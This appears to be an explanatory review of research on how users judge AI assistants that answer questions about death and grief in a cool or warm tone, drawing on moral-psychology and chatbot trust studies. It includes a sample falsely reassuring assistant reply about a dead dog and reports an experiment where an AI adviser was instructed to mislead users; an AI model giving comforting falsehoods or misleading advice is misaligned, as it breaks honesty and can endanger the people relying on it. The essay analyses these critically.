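# How users judge AI assistants that reason coolly about grief, death and loss

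## What is a cool tone, and what do people judge when they hear it?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. Some users ask questions that concern death, such as whether a parent suffered, whether a lump is cancer, or whether to agree to a risky operation for someone who cannot decide. An assistant can answer in a flat, factual tone or a sympathetic one, and its developers have a good deal of control over which. Research on the effects of that choice comes mostly from moral psychology, studies of how people attribute minds to things, and chatbot experiments on less painful subjects. Very little of it has involved people in mourning.

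In a hypothetical case, an eleven-year-old dog named Tilly has died of kidney disease, which the vet found only in its last stage. A week later her owner, who also has a nine-year-old dog, describes the illness to an assistant and asks whether anyone could have saved Tilly. The disease has no cure, but diet and medication started a year earlier would probably have given her more time. The early signs are easy to miss. A blood test would show whether the other dog's kidneys are failing too.

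A cool and accurate reply might run:

> Kidney disease has no cure. Diet and medication can slow it, and starting them a year earlier would probably have given Tilly more time. The early signs, thirst and slight weight loss, are easy to mistake for ageing. Your other dog should have a blood test this month.

A warm and accurate one:

> I'm so sorry about Tilly. After eleven years with her, of course you keep going back over it. Kidney disease has no cure, though diet and medication can slow it. This is hard to read, but starting them a year earlier would probably have given her more time. The early signs, thirst and slight weight loss, are easy to mistake for ageing. I'd recommend a blood test for your other dog this month.

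And a warm and falsely reassuring one:

> I'm so sorry about Tilly. You gave her eleven wonderful years and did everything right. Nothing would have given her another day, and no test could have caught it sooner. I'd hold off on taking your other dog to any more vets for now.

The two accurate replies contain the same facts but differ in tone. Tone here means the emotional colouring of a reply when its factual content is held fixed. Both replies have to include the sentence about the early signs, because it comforts as well as informs. If only the warm reply included it and owners preferred that reply, we couldn't tell whether they liked the sympathy or the information. The falsely reassuring reply keeps the sympathy but changes the facts, which could put the second dog at risk.

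A cool reply, such as "No. Earlier treatment would have made no difference," can also be false. Tone and truth can therefore vary independently in principle, although in practice training a model to be warm has lowered its accuracy. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) separated manner from content in a similar way, in an experiment with 224 people. The assistant's manner was either complimentary or neutral, and its stance either shifted towards the user's or stayed the same. Among assistants that shifted, the complimentary manner lowered users' trust and their sense that the assistant was authentic, while the neutral manner raised both. The experiment was not about bereavement, but it is a reason not to treat flat wording as a sign of candour. An owner who insists that nothing could have helped Tilly might find a cool assistant's agreement more convincing than a gushing one's.

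### Three things "cool" can mean

The cool reply about Tilly is cool in its wording because it answers the question without expressing sympathy. People also call an adviser cool for the advice itself. Suppose the owner asks whether it would have been kinder for the vet to end Tilly's life on the day of the diagnosis, five days before she died. An answer that accepts the earlier death because it would have spared her pain is outcome-weighing advice, which accepts a harm if it prevents a greater one. An answer that refuses to endorse the killing, whatever suffering it would prevent, is rule-based advice. Philosophers call the first kind utilitarian and the second deontological. Either kind can be worded warmly or flatly. For example, "I'm so sorry. Letting her go that first day would have spared her a painful week" is outcome-weighing advice in warm words.

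An assistant can also seem cool because it states that it does not feel grief. This too is separate from how warmly the reply is worded. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026), a workshop paper on empathy in chatbots, gives an example in which a confused user tells a chatbot that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. In the warm reply, the chatbot acknowledges the wish for company and also states that it is not the daughter and cannot come in person. The flat reply to Tilly's owner does not mention the assistant's feelings. "I'm so sorry" is harder to classify. It may be a courtesy, but the owner may take it as a report of a feeling, in which case it adds a claim about the assistant without changing any fact about kidneys.

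When people in an experiment mistrust an adviser who would sacrifice one person to save five, they are reacting to the advice, not its tone. The experiment therefore does not show that they would mistrust the same adviser for speaking plainly about a dead dog.

### Warmth and competence

People tend to judge whoever is talking to them on two dimensions, which Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) call warmth and competence in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*. Warmth is how well-meaning the other person seems, as shown by friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is how able they seem to act on their intentions, and covers intelligence, skill and efficacy. In one set of studies they review, the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people saw everyday social behaviour. Tilly's owner is more or less judging whether the assistant is on their side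 and whether it knows about kidneys.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1946, Solomon Asch had students form an impression of a stranger from a list of traits that included either "warm" or "cold". The word changed how they interpreted the other traits, so that an intelligent person seemed wise if warm but sly if cold. If that carries over to assistants, a cool tone meant to convey information plainly could change how users judge that information. But Asch's students read that the person was cold, while Tilly's owner reads a reply that only lacks signs of warmth. That is a weaker cue, and how far people treat missing warmth as coldness needs to be tested.

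Fiske and colleagues also report that people judge warmth first, give it more weight, and find an unkind act more revealing than a kind one, since anyone can be nice when the occasion demands it. A single curt reply might therefore lower people's view of an assistant's warmth more than many sympathetic replies would raise it, though the research was about people judging other people.

*A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (Fiske et al., 2002) introduced the stereotype content model, which maps how people see social groups by warmth and competence. Many groups score high on one and low on the other. Americans tend to envy rich people, whom they see as competent but cold, and to pity older people, whom they see as warm but incompetent. A cool assistant risks being seen as competent but cold, and an effusive one as warm but incompetent.

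*Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by the proponents of five competing models, divides warmth into friendliness (friendly, sociable) and morality (trustworthy, sincere). It cites evidence that morality does more to shape people's overall opinion of someone. An owner might well find the cool reply unfriendly but honest, and a questionnaire that asks only "how warm was it?" would miss this.

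The result can also depend on whether people judge one reply or compare two. When people judge one individual, they tend to rate a warm person as more competent too. When they compare two targets, they often rate one as warmer and the other as more competent. If the same happens with assistants, an experiment that shows each owner a single reply could find that a cool tone makes the assistant seem less competent, while one that shows both replies side by side could find the opposite.

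### Minds and automata

People take for granted that a human adviser has a mind, but with a machine they also have to decide what sort of mind it has, if any. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a family dog and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered one question, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Across 2,399 completed surveys, ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two clusters. The researchers called the first "experience", the capacity to feel, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. They called the second "agency", the capacity to think and plan, which consisted of self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought.

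Emotion recognition, which the study's *Supporting Online Material* defines as understanding how others are feeling, loaded mainly on agency (0.83, against 0.54 for experience). So Tilly's owner can believe that the assistant has correctly read the misery in the message and still believe that it feels none. Respondents also thought it would be more painful to harm characters that seemed to have more experience, and that characters that seemed to have more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. These correlations are based on 13 characters, and the only machine among them could not hold a conversation.

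Psychologists at Stanford raise a different objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017). They argue that experience and agency may describe how people tell beings apart (dogs from robots, robots from God) but not how they divide up mental life itself. The objection matters less here than it might elsewhere, because the question here is where users place an assistant among other beings.

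The third idea describes what goes wrong when someone seems like a machine or treats others like one. Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, distinguishes two senses of "human". Uniquely human traits, such as refinement, civility, moral sensibility and higher thought, separate people from animals. Human nature consists of traits, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, that people consider typical of humans and deep-seated in them, whether or not other species share those traits. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* classes politeness as uniquely human but not part of human nature, curiosity as the reverse, imagination as both and timidity as neither.

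Denying someone uniquely human traits likens them to an animal, while denying them human nature likens them to an object or automaton, which is inert, cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable with others of its type. Haslam calls the second mechanistic dehumanization. It usually comes with indifference, whereas the animal kind comes with disgust. In an association test he ran with Stephen Loughnan, people linked businesspeople with automata and artists with animals, so dehumanization does not require hatred or conflict. He describes the mechanistic kind as typical of technology and medicine. Critics of modern medicine complain that it standardises procedures, offers little emotional support and neglects what the illness is like for the patient.

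The cool reply about Tilly is civil, well informed and grammatical, so it does well on uniquely human traits. The traits it lacks belong to human nature. An assistant is an automaton, so an owner who regards it as one denies it nothing. The concept still applies to how an adviser who reasons without visible feeling, human or not, can come to look machine-like. It also applies to the owner, who may feel treated as just another case of late-stage kidney disease. These are separate harms, and a study can find either without the other. Haslam also uses "agency" differently from Gray and colleagues. He counts individual agency as part of human nature, whereas their agency includes self-control and moral judgement and is closer to his uniquely human traits.

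### Trust, reliance and perceived honesty

An owner's impression of the assistant is different from what the owner does next. In *Trust in automation*, a review covering systems from autopilots to paper mills, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust can lead to: beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless something gets in the way. In Tilly's case, trust is the owner's confidence in the assistant, and reliance is whether the nine-year-old dog gets a blood test.

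Researchers measure trust mainly by asking for ratings. They measure reliance by watching decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. In 20 of them, people answered a question, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers could count how often final answers agreed with the advice, or how often people switched after seeing it. Neither count measures whether following the advice was a good idea. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so scoring it requires knowing the right answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that this is difficult for health questions, where users usually cannot check what they read. The blood test is about as easy as such cases get, but no experimenter could score whether the owner was right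 to stop feeling guilty.

Perceived honesty is the user's belief, correct or not, that the assistant is telling the truth and not pretending. Researchers can measure it with ratings of sincerity, Sun's ratings of authenticity, or direct questions about deceit.

These responses may not go together. One owner may fully trust the cool reply and still not book the test, because Tilly died in that waiting room. Another may find the assistant cold and dubious but book the test anyway, because it is cheap and they don't want to lose a second dog. A third may judge the cool reply honest, reasoning that nobody would invent such unwelcome news, but have no confidence that the assistant will help. Owners could also rate the falsely reassuring reply as more honest than either accurate one.

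In the laboratory, people sometimes rely on an AI adviser they don't trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In one condition of the first experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each. They rated their likelihood of following this adviser's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them came round to its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with about 40% expected by chance. That figure is probably high because the researchers chose a question on which the student felt unsure for the last conversation, though a bereaved owner asking about kidneys is also unsure.

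The same experiment included a rough test of perceived honesty. Students rated how likely it was that the adviser's errors were honest mistakes, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead. For the adviser that was always wrong, the two ratings were almost equal, 5.7 and 5.9, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. The students knew something was wrong but could not tell what. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, students found an adviser with a record of errors no less persuasive than one with a perfect record. Tilly's owner will never learn the correct answer, because no one can rerun the year with an earlier diagnosis.

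*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. In interviews, students said they trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, because asking the AI was socially easier. Something similar may be true of a person who would be ashamed to ask the vet whether the delay killed the dog, though the students were not dealing with shame or loss.

Companies hold enormous numbers of chat records, but these can't settle such matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that the records show what users type next but mostly don't show their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who types "Thank you, that helps" may or may not go on to have a blood test.

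### How researchers produce the two tones

The simplest way to set an assistant's tone is to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. Branch and Covaci used system prompts to make two assistants from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. They told "EmpathyBot" to use "a warm, relational tone". It had to acknowledge feelings before offering practical guidance, speak in the first person, express care and present the conversation as a shared effort, while staying honest about its limits as an AI system. They told "ProceduralBot" to be "clear, affect-neutral, task-focused". It had to state facts and next steps directly, without emotional language or any suggestion of companionship, and be explicit about what it could and could not do.

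Each assistant then answered the same three messages: one from a person in acute distress, one from the user who takes the chatbot for a daughter, and one about a rejected application. In the distress case, both assistants direct the person to emergency services, a crisis line and someone they trust. The warm assistant adds that it can stay with the person in the conversation. Branch and Covaci worry that this promises company the system cannot provide once the session ends.

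Branch and Covaci aimed to hold the practical direction "broadly steady", which is hard to do. Asked about the rejected application, ProceduralBot offers to pick out the evidence cited and the deadline, and to draft a request for clarification if the notice gives no reasons. EmpathyBot offers none of this, so a user who trusted ProceduralBot more might simply have noticed that it was more useful. Sympathy also adds length. The warm reply about Tilly is much longer than the cool one, and an impatient reader could mark it down for that alone. Branch and Covaci tested no users and present the pairs as material for analysis.

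Other researchers vary the degree of warmth. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) combined minimal, medium and maximal levels of warmth and competence, or of two kinds of empathy, and asked participants to rate the chatbot after each combination. The topics ranged from biology to relationship advice. *Watching AI Think* (2026) kept the chatbot's replies the same and varied the "thinking" displayed alongside them. Emotionally supportive thinking raised the score for perceived empathy from about 46, with no thinking displayed, to 56. Thinking that showed expertise raised the score for understanding and trust from about 62 to 72. The first is the overall score on the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, a ten-item questionnaire, and the second is the score on one of its subscales.

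No known experiment has randomly assigned warm and cool replies to people in mourning and then measured what they thought of the assistant, how much they believed it and what they did. The closest to a clean design is still only a plan. *Mental Health Chatbots* (Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun, 2026) proposes scripts that give identical coping advice in two versions, one with reflective listening and validation and the other with restrained, solution-focused phrasing. Participants would rate the chatbot on scales such as warm–cold, to confirm that the tones came across as intended, and then complete the empathy scale and a standard trust questionnaire. They would also describe, in their own words, moments that felt empathic or inauthentic.

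The plan sensibly excludes people in active crisis and calls for about 50 participants, 25 for each tone. A simple comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, around 0.8 standard deviations. The plan also doesn't measure what participants do afterwards, so even if the study were run with dog owners, it wouldn't record whether the blood test was done. Branch and Covaci leave grief support to future work and single out the risk that a user begins to treat the system as a continuing bond with the one who died.

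## Does reasoning coolly about life and death cost an adviser trust?

Psychologists have studied this mostly through sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which killing one person would save several others. In one of the best known, townspeople are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Unless someone smothers the baby, the soldiers will find the hiding place and kill the people in it. Approving of smothering the baby is the outcome-weighing answer, and rejecting it is the rule-based one. Participants in the experiments learn which answer someone gave and then say what they think of that person. All but one of the experiments vary the answer but not its tone, so their results concern cool reasoning more than cool wording.

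### What people infer from the answer

Rom, Weiss and Conway (2017) ran six such studies for *Judging those who judge*, also a chapter of Rom's doctoral thesis, *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (2017). In the first, 100 American online workers saw a photograph of a student called Brad and his answers to three dilemmas. One was the crying baby dilemma, and in another a doctor could give a vaccine that would kill some patients but save many more. In the third, a restaurant owner could reduce a drug gang's violence by serving peanuts to its severely allergic leader. Brad either accepted the harm in all three dilemmas or refused it in all three. Participants who saw him refuse rated him about a point warmer on a 7-point scale, but more than half a point less competent, than those who saw him accept. They also rated him more moral (5.80 against 4.70).

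The second study, with 200 people, tested whether Brad's reason for accepting harm mattered. About half of them read versions in which the harm achieved little: smothering the baby saved the townspeople from forced labour, not death, and the deadly vaccine cured the common cold. A Brad who accepted these harms was rated no more competent than one who refused, and scored only 3.26 for warmth. Participants evidently gave Brad credit for weighing harm against benefit, and only when the result favoured killing. They did not take willingness to kill in itself as a sign of intelligence.

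In the third study, 121 people read only the crying baby case and rated how far Brad's decision rested on feelings and how far on logical reasoning. When Brad accepted the harm, ratings were 2.9 points lower for feelings and 3.2 points higher for reasoning, much larger differences than for warmth and competence. Statistically, inferred feeling accounted for much of the gap in warmth, and inferred reasoning for much of the gap in competence. A German replication with 120 students in a university cafeteria, some of whom judged a woman instead of a man, again found the link between reasoning and competence, but the link between feeling and warmth was marginal. Both analyses are correlational, because nobody varied how much feeling Brad seemed to have.

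| Study by Rom and colleagues | Warmth if he or she refused | Warmth if accepted | Competence if refused | Competence if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (US) | 5.45 | 4.50 | 4.86 | 5.49 |
| Second (US), harm saves lives | 5.04 | 4.57 | 4.38 | 5.44 |
| Second (US), harm achieves little | 5.62 | 3.26 | 4.97 | 4.72 |
| Third (US) | 5.38 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 5.24 |
| Repeat in Germany | 4.40 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 3.91 |

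When lives were at stake, the Americans rated the accepting Brad less warm than the other Brad, but still above the midpoint of 4. The German students, however, found the accepter cold. The warmth gap in the second study was small and just missed statistical significance (p = .068), so its size is less certain than its direction.

Ratings of morality were correlated with ratings of warmth, but inferred feeling did not directly account for the morality ratings. Rom suggests that people may instead be giving credit for respecting a moral rule. If so, a sympathetic manner could make an adviser who weighs outcomes seem warmer without making them seem much more moral.

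Another 100 people made the reverse inference, predicting Brad's answers after learning only that he was either a very rational person who relied on logic or a sensitive one who relied on his feelings. They thought the rational Brad was more likely to accept the harm than to refuse it (4.92 versus 3.12) and the sensitive Brad was more likely to refuse it (4.59 versus 3.29). Users may therefore expect a flat, logical assistant to weigh outcomes even before it gives any advice.

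In the last study, 107 participants in Germany, 92 of them women, rated how suitable a motorcycle racer named Michael was to be a paediatrician and a hospital manager. Michael could kill a fallen rider by shoving him into a tree to prevent a collision that would kill five others. Agreeing to do so, rather than refusing, lowered his rating as a paediatrician from 5.89 to 2.66 and raised his rating as a manager from 3.61 to 4.57. In a pretest with 120 other people, those who imagined being ill put warmth ahead of competence in a doctor, while those who imagined hiring a hospital manager put competence ahead of warmth.

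An AI assistant doesn't have one fixed role, as a manager or a paediatrician does. Someone deciding whether an elderly parent should have a risky operation might want it to weigh the odds as a manager would, but a month after the parent's funeral the same person might want the warmth of a paediatrician.

*The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven further studies in which people correctly predicted how their answers would affect others' ratings of their warmth and competence. They shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, towards whichever trait the situation favoured. A human adviser who refuses to weigh lives may be doing so partly to influence how others see them.

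### Why people might trust the one who refuses

People who seem cold when reasoning about life and death also tend to seem untrustworthy. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013), whose work Rom reviews, found that people considered someone who accepted such a harm more pragmatic, less empathetic and less moral. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) measured trust itself in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. Their best-known case was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man off a bridge to his death would save five people on the tracks below. Participants rated people who refused to push as more trustworthy than those who would push. They also gave the refusers more money in a game where they depended on the other player to return a share. Several independent research groups have found the same preference.

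Everett and colleagues explain this difference in trust by partner choice. People need friends and colleagues who won't sacrifice them to save more people, and someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five others might make the same calculation about them. Someone who rules out killing offers more assurance. On this account, people treat an answer to the dilemma mainly as evidence of how the person giving it would treat them.

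People who decided by weighing outcomes lost less trust when they described the decision as very difficult, presumably because the difficulty showed that the victim mattered to them. Similarly, Tetlock (2002) found that people thought worse of those who reached such decisions quickly. Both findings are a problem for an assistant, which answers within seconds. It might keep more trust by acknowledging that the choice is hard, although users may not believe that a machine found it hard.

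A rival explanation is that people prefer others to be predictable, and someone who follows rules is easier to predict than someone who weighs outcomes. Myers and Everett (2025) review the evidence in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* and call it mixed. Participants in the 2016 experiments preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral norm, to someone who kept every rule whatever harm resulted. This is evidence that predictability isn't the full explanation. But when Turpin and colleagues (2021) made people who weigh outcomes seem more predictable, participants no longer judged them less moral than people who follow rules.

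An AI assistant is not a partner in the ordinary sense, since it cannot push anyone off a bridge and nobody will need its loyalty in a crisis. If partner choice fully explained the loss of trust, outcome-weighing advice should reduce trust in an AI adviser much less than in a human one. Users arguably do have something at stake, because the same system might later advise a hospital on which patient gets the last bed, but it is doubtful that ordinary users think that far ahead.

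### The same advice from a person and from an AI

Myers and Everett compared human and AI advisers in four pre-registered studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas. In one, such as the crying baby, the victim's death was the means of saving the others. In the other, it was a side effect, as when redirecting poisonous gas away from six patients would kill a soldier in another room. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice, citing the greater good, or rejected it, arguing that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Each participant saw either two human advisers or two AI advisers, one giving each kind of advice. The human and AI advisers gave the same brief, unemotional justifications.

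Participants trusted the AI less than the human, with a standardised effect of 0.12 in this study and 0.29 in the second, where the researchers had chosen their sample sizes to detect a small-to-medium effect of 0.3. Participants were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues and more likely to blame anyone who followed its advice. Still, they tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

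Participants trusted the outcome-weighing adviser, who recommended the sacrifice, less when the death was a means to an end and more when it was a side effect. Their own opinions followed the same pattern, with 70% favouring the sacrifice in the side-effect cases but only 42% in the others. Much of the apparent distrust of cool reasoning is therefore disagreement with its conclusion. When Myers and Everett controlled for how much each person agreed with the advice, participants still trusted the rule-based adviser more in both kinds of case, but the coefficient was only 0.09, compared with 0.48 and 0.58 for agreement.

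The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas in which the death was a means to an end and added others about whom to help. In one of these, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants trusted an adviser who told Janet to help her mother more than one who told her to build the houses. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' agreement with the advice, but a difference of 0.11 remained in the killing dilemmas. Disagreement seems to explain why people place less trust in an adviser who puts strangers before family, but it doesn't fully explain their lower trust in one who endorses deliberate killing.

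After the same adjustment, human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers for endorsing the killing. Partner choice predicts this, although the first study found no such difference and the AI advisers lost trust too. The difference may also have a simpler cause. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave rule-based advice than when it weighed outcomes, and the reverse was true for humans. If people expect an AI to count lives, they learn little about it when it does. Myers and Everett suggest this could be useful because an AI could raise an option that a human adviser would avoid for fear of looking callous.

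Two further studies examined consistency. In the larger one, 377 participants read about an armed man who offers to call off an explosion if James kills a randomly chosen colleague. They saw how four advisers, not labelled as human or AI, judged three versions of the case. One adviser always approved the killing and one always rejected it. The third changed from rejection to approval when the number saved rose from five to about a thousand, and the fourth changed its judgment only when James became Julie. Participants trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing the most and the fourth adviser the least. They trusted the one who always approved about as much as the one who responded to the numbers. Predictability therefore increased trust, but the adviser's consistent opposition to killing increased it more. When the researchers revealed that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5% of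 participants picked the one who always approved the killing as the most likely.

In the first two studies, people who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with a human. Myers and Everett think participants saw the AI's good advice as more of a fluke. If someone asks an assistant several questions during a parent's illness, one sound answer might build less trust than it would from a doctor.

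These are all ratings of trust, and a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the adviser has less influence. In a pre-registered experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* found that moral advice was no more persuasive with an argument attached, whether participants believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. If people can follow a recommendation as readily without reasons as with them, the reasoning in a cool reply may affect their opinion of the adviser more than their decision.

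### When people have talked to the chatbot first

The participants in these studies read a few lines about an adviser they had never met. In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) let people talk to the chatbot first. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment, with comments from Zhang, in the PsyPost article *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants came from a Chinese online panel and were mostly young and urban, and most had at least a bachelor's degree. Each had a twenty-turn conversation of about six minutes on personal stress and how to cope with it. The warm chatbot expressed care and used emojis, while the competent one was formal, efficient and logical.

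Participants then read a dilemma in which people might be harmed but not die, or one in which lives were at stake. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted a harm to prevent a greater one or refused to cause it. Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was. They also rated its "moral agency" (the capacity to make deliberate choices and answer for them) and "moral emotion" (the capacity to feel or express concern, sympathy and care). Neither the warm nor the competent style had much effect by itself on ratings of moral agency or moral emotion.

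People's judgments of the chatbots depended on the stakes. In the milder dilemma, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. In the life-or-death dilemma, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the competent one, particularly when it recommended the choice based on weighing outcomes. The high-stakes advantage Dolan reports is in these attributions, and concluding that people trusted the competent chatbot more would go slightly beyond them. Zhang does interpret the results that way, telling Dolan that trust depends on whether the style suits the situation.

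The competent chatbot was formal and stressed logic and efficiency, so it displayed expertise as well as withholding sympathy. Either could have produced the result, which therefore may not be due to a cool tone. The warm chatbot used emojis, which many people would find out of place shortly before a decision about who should die. A warm style without them might have done better.

Zhang's participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save a greater number than they did when it refused. This surprised Zhang and directly contradicts Rom and colleagues' earlier finding that accepting such a harm made Brad seem much less guided by feeling.

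Some of the conflict may arise because the studies asked different questions. Rom and colleagues asked how far feelings had driven the decision, while Zhang and Zhao asked about concern and care. A person can decide by counting lives and still care about everyone affected. Zhang suggests that participants took the chatbot's answer as a sign that it wanted to save as many lives as possible. Myers and Everett measured trust, which is different from moral emotion, so people could see a little more moral emotion in a chatbot and still trust it somewhat less.

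It may also matter that Brad is human. People assume he has feelings, so when he refuses to smother a baby, they can imagine him recoiling at the thought. They may not assume this of a chatbot, so its refusal might look like a company's safety rule. In that case, the chatbot would seem more interested in the people involved if it weighed the outcomes. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, and the British participants still trusted an AI slightly more if it refused.

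Another possible explanation is agreement, which had a strong influence in the British studies. If more of the Chinese participants already favoured the sacrifice, they could have thought better of a chatbot that recommended it. Nationality alone is a weaker explanation. In a study of about 23,000 people in 22 countries, Everett and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted political leaders less when those leaders endorsed harm for the greater good, though the study concerned pandemic policies, such as compulsory tracing devices, not chatbots.

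The designs also differ. The British participants saw one adviser recommend a sacrifice and another reject one, which may have drawn their attention to the principle. Each Chinese participant heard a single answer from a chatbot after discussing their stress with it for six minutes. That conversation might have made them judge the answer more charitably, or made the answer seem less central to the study.

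One experiment that found a slight difference in an unexpected direction is not enough to overturn a result that many groups have found for human advisers. But it does weaken the assumption that the result also applies to chatbots, especially since it is the only one of these experiments in which participants talked to a chatbot.

### When cleverness passes for good intentions

The competent chatbot may have done better at high stakes partly because people tend to infer good character from intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026) documented this tendency in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a set of nine pre-registered UK studies with 3,895 people. Participants typically read about an AI or a man whom experts had assessed as very high or very low in intelligence. They expected both the AI and the man to be more moral when described as highly intelligent.

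That might be reasonable if "moral" meant knowing what people consider right and wrong. So in later studies the researchers defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and separated moral knowledge from the motivation to avoid harm, help others and be fair. One of these studies, with 362 people, described a scientific breakthrough that made an unintelligent OmegaAI or an unintelligent Tom extremely intelligent. Ratings of the AI's moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, about twice the rise for Tom (0.56). Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

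The inference is risky because a system can be very good at pursuing its goals without having good ones. AI safety researchers call this the orthogonality thesis. In the final study, people who expected a bigger improvement in an agent's moral motivation also expected a bigger increase in its trustworthiness. Expected gains in moral knowledge did not predict this increase once the analysis accounted for motivation. Participants therefore seem to have trusted the agent more because they assumed it had good intentions, for which they had no evidence.

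If users make the same inference from an assistant's manner, a cool, expert reply could lose trust by seeming unfriendly and regain some by seeming intelligent. That would help explain why neither the warm nor the competent style was better throughout Zhang and Zhao's experiment. But participants had to accept an expert's judgment that OmegaAI was intelligent, whereas users have to judge an assistant's intelligence from its replies, and a flat tone is not obviously a sign of it. Participants in the final study also expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous, so its intelligence was not purely an advantage.

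### From a stranger's dilemma to one's own loss

Participants in these experiments judged someone else's decision about fictional strangers. A grieving person usually asks an assistant something different, such as whether their father was in pain or whether the ambulance came too late. Those questions don't involve trading some lives for others, so an adviser who weighs outcomes and one who follows rules could give the same answer.

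Decisions about ending a life, such as turning off a ventilator or putting down a sick dog, are closer to the sacrificial dilemmas, but the benefit usually goes to the one who dies. Smothering the baby helps the townspeople, whereas ending Tilly's life on the day of her diagnosis would have spared Tilly herself several days of pain. An adviser who approves of ending her life is not sacrificing her for anyone else, so users have little reason to fear that the adviser would sacrifice them. Everett and colleagues found an exception of this kind in 2016. As Rom notes, the preference for people who refused to kill did not hold when the victim was going to die anyway and begged for mercy.

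In nearly all of the dilemmas, the person who weighs outcomes also takes drastic action, while the person who follows a rule holds back. In a hospital this can be reversed, because someone weighing outcomes may favor stopping treatment, while someone following a rule that life must be preserved may favor another operation. Rom expects that people might draw different conclusions about character if weighing outcomes were separated from taking action, but these studies did not do that.

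The largest difference is that a bereaved user may be the person who made the decision. Participants had no personal stake in whether Brad was right, unlike a woman who agreed to turn off her husband's ventilator and asks an assistant months later whether she should have. If agreement matters to her as much as it did to the British participants, her trust in the reply will depend heavily on whether it matches what she now believes about her decision. An answer that weighs outcomes could be the kinder one, because it would tell her that she spared him weeks of suffering with no prospect of recovery. An answer that keeps to the rule against ending a life would tell her, however gently, that she had done something wrong.

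## Does a cool tone make an assistant seem to have less of a mind?

A cool tone probably doesn't make an assistant seem to have much less of a mind, because most people credit an assistant with almost no feelings to begin with. A widow who asks one whether she was right to agree to turn off her husband's ventilator is unlikely to think it can grieve, whatever its tone. Warm wording makes a chatbot seem more human, but seeming human affects trust less than the quality of its answers does, and a machine that seems to have feelings creates other problems.

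### How much mind people grant an AI

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 US adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a dinner plate to an adult human. Each participant saw about half of them, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated from 0 to 100 how capable each was of making plans and controlling itself (agency) and of feeling pain and pleasure (experience).

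The AI systems averaged between 22 and 39 for agency, above a hard drive and below a toddler. For experience, they averaged between 5 and 17, compared with 97 for an adult human. ChatGPT's experience score was not statistically different from a rock's. Jennie, a robotic puppy, had the highest experience score of the AI systems.

Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues think this is because Replika is emotionally expressive, but they also described it to participants as having "a virtual human-like body". Wysa, a mental-health chatbot whose description promised empathic conversation, scored no higher than ChatGPT, so telling people that a chatbot is empathic may not persuade them that it feels anything. But participants held Wysa and Replika to a higher moral standard than ChatGPT, either thinking it more wrong for them to harm someone or holding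 them more responsible for bad outcomes. People may expect better behaviour from a chatbot that offers emotional support even if they think it has no mind.

The ratings for experience are already so close to zero that a cool tone can hardly lower them. An experiment that compares the two tones is more likely to find that a warm tone raises them. But the ratings are based on short descriptions, and someone who has spent several nights talking to an assistant about their dead husband may judge it differently.

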